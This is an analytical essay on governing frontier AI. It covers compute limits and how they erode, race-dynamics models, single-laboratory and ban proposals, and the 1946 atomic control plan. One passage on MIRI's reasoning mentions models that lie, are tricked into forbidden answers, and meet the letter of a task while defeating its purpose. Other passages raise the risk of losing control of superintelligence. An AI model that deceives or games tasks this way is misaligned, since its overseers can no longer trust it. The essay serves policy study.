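The company EvolutionaryScale reported in 2024 that the largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That is seven per cent over MAGIC's limit, so the run would be illegal, although ESM3 can't plan, hold a conversation or write software. Aguirre's test would permit it, and he expects even superhuman narrow systems to fall well below his own compute limit.

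Exempting biology would allow some narrow systems that are dangerous themselves, for instance because they could help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one. An exemption would also require inspectors to examine the training data, since otherwise anyone could describe a general model as a biological one.

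In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model may need only 10^23 operations to train, yet have much of the ability of a larger model that needed 10^26. A rule that applies to each training run separately would allow the small model. *Keep the Future Human* would also count the computation upstream of a model, including the larger model's training, which closes this gap in theory.

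Upstream counting depends on knowing where the training data came from. The public web now contains a great deal of text written by chatbots, so a developer who copied it would have to count some of the chatbots' computation without knowing how much. The rule would also apply to models the laboratory gave away. If MAGIC distilled a small medical model from one of its reserved systems and gave it to hospitals, that model would be over the limit, and the treaty would need an exception.

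Several permitted tools, each lawful on its own, may become both general and autonomous when joined into an agent. For example, one model could draw up plans, a second write code, and a third search the web, while an ordinary program passes messages between them until a task is finished. Pesce suggests in *Turing Police* that good enough software around Gemma 4, a fairly limited model, could bring it close to a much more powerful and regulated one, but he gives no measurement.

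Compute rules work badly for systems assembled from existing parts, because the person who joins the parts trains nothing, and monitors who check whether chips are training or running models would see only permitted use. *Keep the Future Human* would count all the networks behind an output together. ControlAI would require a separate licence for applications built on licensed models, but this would miss an agent assembled entirely from models too small to need a licence. Regulators could extend the requirement to small models, but then, as Pesce fears, nearly every business use of AI might need vetting, at a cost greater than the savings.

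Some open-weight models already exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in Miotti's draft treaty. The *International Agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Anyone may download these models, and people around the world already have. The draft treaty would prohibit possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, so as worded it would require everyone with a copy to delete it. A government can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it can't find every downloaded copy, because the file fits on a portable drive.

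The two limits also treat modified versions of existing models differently, because MAGIC's applies to training runs and Miotti's to systems. If a developer fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1 with another 10^22 operations, the new run is a hundredth of MAGIC's limit, but the resulting system is four times Miotti's.

### What the repairs would cost

The usual reply to this erosion is to lower the limit as methods improve. If the compute needed for the same abilities falls threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep them out of reach. If the compute falls sixteenfold a year, the limit would have to drop that far in two years. The sixteen unmonitored chips that the *International Agreement* allows could do that much computation in three days, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of computers, including many in universities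 and ordinary firms. The ban would also cover a larger number of scientific models like ESM3.

The limit would also need frequent review. Miotti's draft treaty requires the parties to meet at least once a year, but a limit could become three to sixty times too loose between annual meetings. The draft has the member states review the limit and makes an international agency responsible for adjusting it, without explaining whose decision prevails.

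Governments could instead slow the erosion by restricting research on more efficient training. The *International Agreement* would do this and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This addresses the cause, but it loses the main advantage of compute limits, which is that inspectors can count chips, whereas an idea for a better algorithm can start on one person's laptop. The restriction would also limit what scientists may study and publish, and many of the same methods make protein models and other permitted tools cheaper. starship006 expects laboratories to push as hard as they can against rules that interfere with their basic work.

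The simplest way to handle existing models is to leave them in use. Under the *International Agreement*, people could keep using current AI systems, but nobody could train a new one above the limit. Governments would not have to hunt for downloaded copies, and businesses would keep the products they rely on.

A freeze would leave some companies with models trained with hundreds of times more compute than any newcomer could legally use, and that advantage would last until better methods closed the gap. Customers could keep making those models more capable by improving the software around them. A freeze would also give every developer a reason to finish its largest possible training run before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could prevent that rush by backdating the cut-off, but they would then have to withdraw models that people were already using.

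## The argument for a single developer, and its rivals

A limit that inspectors must keep lowering, until it reaches universities and ordinary firms, needs a strong justification. Supporters of an exclusive laboratory seldom set theirs out step by step, but the papers by Hausenloy and colleagues and MacAskill together contain an argument with five premises:

1. Developers who compete with one another cut back on safety.
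2. No developer can afford to slow down alone.
3. A sole developer could pause whenever it needed to.
4. A ban that let nobody continue would forgo the benefits of advanced AI and would be hard to maintain.
5. A monopoly shared by several countries is less likely to provoke conflict than one held by a single country.

The proposal would limit development to one laboratory in order to avoid competition, let that laboratory build advanced AI in order to avoid the drawbacks of a total ban, and have several states own it in order to reduce the risk of conflict.

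### Does competition make developers cut safety?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this claim into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. The model has four variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *s* is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
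- *µ* sets how much skill matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, a team can't easily make up for lack of skill by skimping on safety.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

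Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them then choose the same s and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its precautions by a small d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains d × s × e/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk d of disaster, so it loses d/n. Teams stop lowering their precautions when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

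With five teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team keeps only a fifth of full safety, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. With two teams, the risk is 50 per cent. The other figures in this table, also for µ = 1, come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
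| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the risk, and a joint laboratory might achieve both. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But in their model, having fewer teams doesn't always reduce the risk. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. In that case only a weak team takes risks, and it is unlikely that all five are weak.

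The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that each chooses its precautions once, and that no government, customer or court can punish a careless team. The most important assumption for the laboratory is that any team can choose complete safety. A single team with no rival would therefore choose s = 1 and run no risk. The formula above doesn't apply to this case because it includes the gain from beating a rival. The model shows how competition could make a solvable safety problem worse, but it can't show that a monopolist would solve the problem.

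There is also some behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers playing a game are in a very different position from a company with lawyers and a reputation, but the result fits the premise.

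### Can a developer slow down alone?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger.

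A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger to outweigh what the company loses by waiting. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe. A rule binding all three companies, set to maximise their joint value, would accept a month of delay that removed at least 0.25 percentage points of hazard, just enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company would require about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points, and it requires another 7.5 points because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the market.

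The racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. Gan acknowledges that this choice is part of the reason competition accounts for so much of the danger in the model.

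Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about rivals slowing down together. In their model, two firms continually adjust their speed while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can see the other's progress and respond to it.

The result depends on how dangerous it is to race. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the two firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Above 1, a firm could do better by slowing down even if its rival kept racing, so racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values, the firms will continue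 whatever they are both already doing, whether that is pacing themselves or racing. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slowed while its rival kept racing would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced. The loss is under 2 per cent, but it still gives the leader a reason not to slow down first.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis count only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to slow them down might still be unacceptable to everyone else. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company that cheats and keeps its new models hidden for long enough can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made their race more dangerous, but their teams act only once and can't reward restraint or punish cheating. Real companies compete for years, so the register of models and the inspections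 that any treaty needs would probably help.

Neither model requires a single developer. Gan's common rule leaves three companies in business, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes restrain each other without government involvement.

The heads of the companies have made the same complaint about acting alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. Gan cites Amodei's objection that a company that slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that Musk had earlier indicated he joined the race because he believed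 it would happen without him.

The people making these statements would profit from being allowed to continue, and OpenAI's pause that September shows that a company can stop for a while. But a long pause by one company, or even one country, would achieve less. The *International Agreement* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

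### What would a sole developer do with its lead?

A single developer could pause without falling behind a rival, but its members might not want to. They might want profits, new medicines or weapons, or suspect that someone outside was cheating.

In Gan's model, the benefit of pausing comes entirely from what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, delay would only leave dangerous systems in use for longer, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. A laboratory that pauses therefore needs useful research that it can do without a stronger model.

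MacAskill would use the monopoly partly to go faster. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes that Intelsat for AGI fund training runs much larger than would otherwise happen, "e.g. 3x or 10x larger". Governments could help by promising to buy chips years in advance, commissioning power stations and waiving planning rules. He admits this would accelerate AI, but says he would gladly accept earlier AGI if the developers had more control over it, including the ability to stop and start.

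If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a training run three times larger brings abilities forward by about a year, and one ten times larger by about two. Outsiders who kept to the old run size would need about two years of better methods to match the tenfold run. MacAskill's project would therefore gain a lead of about two years but reach dangerous abilities two years sooner, which improves safety only if the project then uses that lead to go slowly. If outsiders also used more computing power, the lead would be shorter.

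His plan is also less exclusive than MAGIC. Members could train their own models freely up to 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Above that, they would need the project's approval and checks that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research.

### A ban with no laboratory

The *International Agreement*, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the most direct alternative, a ban on large training runs with no exemption for a joint laboratory. MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so it makes little difference who builds it.

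Their reasoning starts with model weights, which no one can edit to give a model a chosen goal. Developers haven't managed to stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or to stop models from lying and from meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. Making a system much cleverer than its makers reliably pursue their goals is harder still. An international organisation would have the same tools and gaps in knowledge as the companies.

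MIRI's researchers also do not think that the laboratory could safely use early AGI to solve the safety problem. The first systems might not be clever enough, and cleverer ones might already be dangerous. Human-level systems might also be misaligned, which would make their advice on safety hard to trust. The researchers would accept a halt lasting decades, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far above what regulators allow in the nuclear industry. They want the halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards governments would have to control who runs that model as well as who trains new ones.

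They concede that the agreement would give up useful AI, cost the United States its lead, hurt financial markets and create some openings for authoritarian governments. But the loss relative to MAGIC is smaller than it looks, because both plans would allow narrow tools and MAGIC would release no advanced general system until it could show the system was safe. A citizen of a member state might notice no difference between the two plans for at least the first few years.

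It is less clear whether a laboratory would make the ban easier to maintain. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its unique resources to attract the best researchers, who might otherwise be tempted to join a secret project. MIRI's researchers estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, so the laboratory could conceivably employ a large fraction of them. States would also find it easier to sign if they expected profits and discoveries from the laboratory.

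A working laboratory would, however, keep finding better methods. The *International Agreement* cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. If an employee leaked a comparable discovery, secret projects would gain those two years. MIRI would therefore restrict all such research. Its own plan could also fail. Its researchers expect that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a covert project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

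MIRI includes a cautious, globally monitored joint project among its possible conditions for ending the halt. The practical disagreement is whether the laboratory should be created before or after alignment research has a strong record of success.

### Would shared ownership prevent conflict?

A national project could alarm other states enough to make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat by the rival, war, or humanity's loss of control over AI.

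Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could cause a war. Governments can count missiles but can't easily measure an adversary's AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Military systems that make decisions faster would leave leaders less time to think. One side might also fear that the other would soon be able to find the submarines and mobile missile launchers it relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Other scholars think that countermeasures would defeat systems for finding these weapons, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make a state quick to strike.

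This supports the view that a national monopoly is dangerous, but it supports an international one only if the rivals belong to it. Under MacAskill's plan, only the United States and eight allies would be founding members, although he would encourage China to join later. He lists as a disadvantage, compared with a plan led by the United Nations, the danger that China stays out, "which could lead to racing or conflict". China might see little difference between an American project and one in which the United States holds most of the votes.

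Enforcing a monopoly could also cause conflict. Under the *International Agreement*, states would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country building superintelligence, and could then disrupt the work by other means. MAGIC would face the same problem with any country that refused to stop. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. A safety agreement that included China could help with this without requiring a shared laboratory.

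### Keeping the companies

Nick Bostrom, who helped build the race model in 2013, has since proposed an arrangement much closer to how AI is developed now. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving development to one or more companies, opening their shares to investors around the world, and having governments regulate them. He doesn't claim great confidence in the proposal and presents it as an option to compare with others.

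In his most detailed example, a single "AGI Corp" trades publicly in the United States. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares would carry extra votes, and the company might reserve those for citizens of countries that accepted a safety framework. The American government could block an unsafe product but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise credible, the company would put some data centres abroad and might give a group of countries keys they could use together to switch off the American ones.

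Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership of the leading company would rest on property law, which people already understand and trust, whereas a new treaty organisation would take years to set up and nobody could know how well it would work. Rival powers that owned part of the company would have less reason to race or sabotage it. He also thinks share ownership would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people if the United States ran it. He estimates that stakes in a US project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership would still be extremely unequal, at about 0.90 to 0.92.

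Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He argues that if AGI is like other technologies, competition gives faster progress and better value to customers. If the leading developer must be able to pause at a critical point, he accepts that competitors close behind would be dangerous, and suggests that the United States could license one company and press other countries to ban their own developers. This version accepts the argument for a single developer, but makes that developer an American company instead of an international laboratory. Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental body than for an American corporation.

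The promise not to seize the company is the weakest part of the plan, because the temptation to break it would be greatest when the company was most valuable. Its shareholders would also lose money during a pause, as would the members of MacAskill's project, who would receive returns in proportion to what they invested.

Others would let several companies develop advanced AI and regulate them. MacAskill, who prefers an international project, accepts that private enterprise would concentrate less power and probably innovate more. Defenders of private enterprise add that heavy government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies, a warning Fudenberg and Koh attribute to critics of pacing.

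Much would depend on what the rules covered. In Gan's model, when all three companies must spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 per cent. Gan expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed. A binding speed limit works far better in the model, but regulators would need to see inside the companies to enforce it, and it would have to cover foreign companies too.

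Gan also considers having every company publish its research findings immediately, which is almost the opposite of a secret laboratory. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies would delay publication and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### Would the laboratory build what it was meant to prevent?

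The single-laboratory plan would ban everyone else from making systems that might escape human control, while the laboratory itself worked towards such systems. MIRI's researchers consider this the plan's main fault. Without competitors, the laboratory would have one less reason to be careless, but it could still lose control through ignorance.

Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC must stop whenever it lacks a proof of safety. If the laboratory kept strictly to this rule, the objection would lose most of its force.

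One of the two remaining difficulties is technical. MIRI's researchers expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when people could no longer recover from a mistake. A long run of safe small steps might therefore give false confidence about the next one.

The other problem is political. Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify who would judge the proof or what would happen if a powerful member wanted to continue without one. Suppose that after three years without an approved design, one member's intelligence service reports a secret project abroad. The member asks the laboratory to resume and threatens to withdraw if it refuses. The others can't quickly disprove the report. If the member leaves, it will take its experts home and start a national project, so the remaining members will be tempted to give in. They would then be in the same position as the companies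 that could not slow down alone.

Gan's figures suggest that, under a compromise, the companies would have to limit capability research to less than a thousandth of their computing power for almost six years to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If impatient members allowed a delay of at most twelve months, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

The treaty would therefore need to make stopping the default and require several bodies to agree before work resumed. CIGI's plan comes closer to this than MAGIC does, because a monitoring agency and a political council would both have to approve each dangerous system. MacAskill's draft requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model, but doesn't list starting a training run among the decisions that need one. The United States, which would hold a majority of votes, could apparently order a run as long as it complied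 with a safety policy that two thirds of the votes had approved.

An approval procedure cannot bind a member that is willing to leave. Its partners could cut off its supply of new chips and chipmaking equipment, which Forethought lists among the threats allies might use to persuade the United States to join. That would slow the departing member's later projects, but the member could still use the data centres already on its territory, and MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States.

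## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body take over all dangerous atomic work and that nobody else be allowed to do it. This is the closest historical precedent for an exclusive laboratory. The plan's designers also considered what would happen if a member broke away and kept the atomic plants on its territory.

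The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The other four were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and senior executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Their study, published in March 1946, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

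### Why inspection alone would fail

Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants first tried to design an inspection system. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), they concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security if countries kept their own atomic industries. Making fuel for power stations is nearly the same work as making explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what a plant's owner intended to do with the product.

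Inspecting a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would take about 300 people, who would have to check staff as well as instruments and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. The host population would resent them. Good scientists would not want a career of auditing, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new kinds of factory. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a strong reason to start secret work of its own.

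Barnard and colleagues proposed making the activity itself illegal, whatever its purpose. If only an international body could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation from the day it opened. Inspectors would still have to find the mine, but they would not have to prove what the ore was for.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The body would be called the Atomic Development Authority. Barnard and colleagues classed an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, or turning these into a weapon. Countries and companies could carry out other activities, mostly under licence.

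| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium, and making and extracting plutonium | The Authority only | Produces the explosive |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
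| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Countries, under licence | Too little material to matter |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Countries, under licence and supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |

Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs unless the substance is removed, which requires a complex plant. Countries would lease this fuel from the Authority. The Authority's own dangerous reactors would produce power as well as fuel, so it would end up with about half of the world's atomic power.

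The line was uncertain. Barnard and colleagues warned that better methods might one day make denatured material usable in weapons. In April, after public questions about denaturing, the government assembled a group of Manhattan Project scientists to assess it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Barnard and colleagues expected to redraw the line as knowledge changed, and they wanted the Authority to lead the world in research, including bomb research, so that it could judge where to draw it.

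### Why the plants would be spread out

The Authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, and Barnard and colleagues thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed distributing plants and stockpiles so that no country had much more than another. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs.

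MAGIC, with its single site in a neutral country, has no such balance. A network of laboratories might have one, but model weights would make it harder to keep. A country that seized an atomic plant would still need months to make a bomb, whereas one that seized a data centre would have a working copy of the model at once. The balance would hold only if the other members had copies too, and each additional copy would need protection.

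### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its monopoly and the dispersed plants. He loosened the ownership rule to allow the Authority either ownership or managerial control of dangerous activities.

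Baruch's main addition to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was punishment. The treaty would fix penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto any penalty, but Baruch insisted that none of them be able to veto these. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for long debates. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

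Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had already written that the plan did not require the United States to stop production at the outset. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition, but Soviet readers could see that advantage as a reason to refuse.

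### The Soviet answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Under his draft treaty, countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months. Two committees would then study the exchange of scientific information and ways to prevent harmful uses. He wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. In July he said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

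Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under the American schedule, the Soviet Union would admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet schedule, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The Soviet position did change. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, urged Moscow to abandon its "passive defense" because it made the Soviet Union appear to oppose all verification. In November, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the end of the year Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote,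 but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands (Kihss, 1946, in the New York Herald Tribune). The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan stalled. The General Assembly endorsed it in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, according to an American government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

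### Why it failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have refused any terms. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway thinks the Soviet leaders followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or desirable. Four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

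Gromyko's remark therefore supports a second explanation, that the American terms were unacceptable. According to *International Control*, a history from the American energy department's OSTI, the United States would not surrender its bombs without controls it trusted, because it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and feared Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the episode might teach about AI, find that the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan.

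Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations probably did more harm than good. The report adopted in December noted that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which does not require a Security Council vote. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant, the other powers would have had to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rule.

Mistrust over the order of steps could have ended the talks even if both governments had been sincere. This dispute continued after the argument over the veto ended. In November 1948 the Soviet delegation's instructions still treated quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

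Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. The evidence supports them. Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan, because the Soviet programme was already under way and the sequence remained in dispute. Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered an offer to stop American production first, because Truman's government never made one. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

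### How far the analogy with AI holds

Uranium suited a monopoly better than computing power does. Barnard and colleagues could treat every unauthorised mine as a violation because uranium had few ordinary uses. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted service. Inspectors would have to judge what a lawful data centre was doing, a task the 1946 consultants thought hopeless. Copying their method would mean giving the laboratory ownership of all advanced chips or the factories that make them. The *International Agreement* would monitor nearly all such chips but leave them with their owners.

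The consultants also assumed that the underlying science would not change. They wrote that large-scale fusion on Earth was impossible for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Their boundary still worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off and therefore needs uranium or plutonium. A limit on training compute has no equivalent protection against better algorithms.

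In 1946 the US government had the bombs, the plants and most of the knowledge, and could offer to hand them over. Today the most advanced AI models belong to competing companies, mainly in the United States and China, and an American president who offered to pool them would first have to take them over or pay for them. Barnard and colleagues raised a smaller version of this problem, how to compensate the owners of uranium deposits, and left it unresolved.

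The smaller gap between rivals in AI might make the order of steps easier to settle than it was in 1946. If the two leading countries are months apart, as MIRI's researchers estimate, both could stop large training runs on the same day, and neither would have to surrender a monopoly before the other acted. They would still have to agree about models they had already trained, and they would have less time to negotiate than governments had in 1946. The consultants then expected the American lead to disappear within five to twenty years, and the Soviet Union ended it in three and a half.

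Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Atomic energy had an uncertain economic value in the 1940s, whereas AI was already a major commercial technology when they wrote. The dangers of AI are also harder to picture than those of the bomb, whose effects everyone could see at Hiroshima. The advantage from nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops helping. They thought AI control was favoured by today's great powers knowing more about each other and having less directly opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did in the 1940s, though they wrote this in 2021, before the American controls on chip exports to China.

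### What lasted

Several of the consultants' ideas reappear in the AI proposals. MAGIC and the joint laboratory proposed by CIGI would each reserve the dangerous work for one body, and CIGI would also redraw the line between dangerous and other work as knowledge changed. A ban on training runs above a fixed size would make such runs illegal regardless of motive, just as the ban on mines would have done for mining. The laboratory's research would help it understand the dangers it guards against, as the Authority's research was meant to do.

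Governments abandoned the plan for common ownership of mines and plants. The United Nations dissolved its commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Its inspectors check facilities that countries run themselves, which is close to the arrangement Barnard and colleagues had rejected. Joint ownership returned only on a smaller scale, in shared uranium enrichment. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this history to superintelligence and suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

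ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws a milder lesson, that countries resist giving up sovereignty even for the good of humanity, and that agreements should make it easier for them. It describes the power that states give up in arms control as largely symbolic. That description does not fit the 1946 plan, under which a foreign authority would have owned or managed mines and plants on its members' territory, and it would not fit an exclusive laboratory either.

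Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but many more run reactors and have never built a bomb. The consultants, who saw little hope in inspecting national industries, would probably have been surprised that the weaker system did so well. This record offers little reassurance to supporters of an exclusive laboratory, because the world has survived several failures to stop countries getting the bomb, while they fear that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal.

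## Shared uranium enrichment: fuel-cycle centres and Urenco

Uranium enrichment is the closest governments have come to the joint ownership proposed in the 1946 plan. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have shared an enrichment company, Urenco, for more than fifty years. Most other countries that wanted enrichment plants built their own.

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is slightly heavier uranium-238, and enrichment removes some of it. In a gas centrifuge, the main modern method, uranium gas spins rapidly in a cylinder, the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and pipes draw off gas richer in uranium-235 from nearer the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many in a chain called a cascade.

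Most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 3.5 per cent, and weapons customarily use about 93 per cent, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the report of an expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of the enrichment work comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel has about 28. By the expert group's count, reaching reactor grade takes six tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade, and reaching 20 per cent, which some research reactors use, takes nine tenths.

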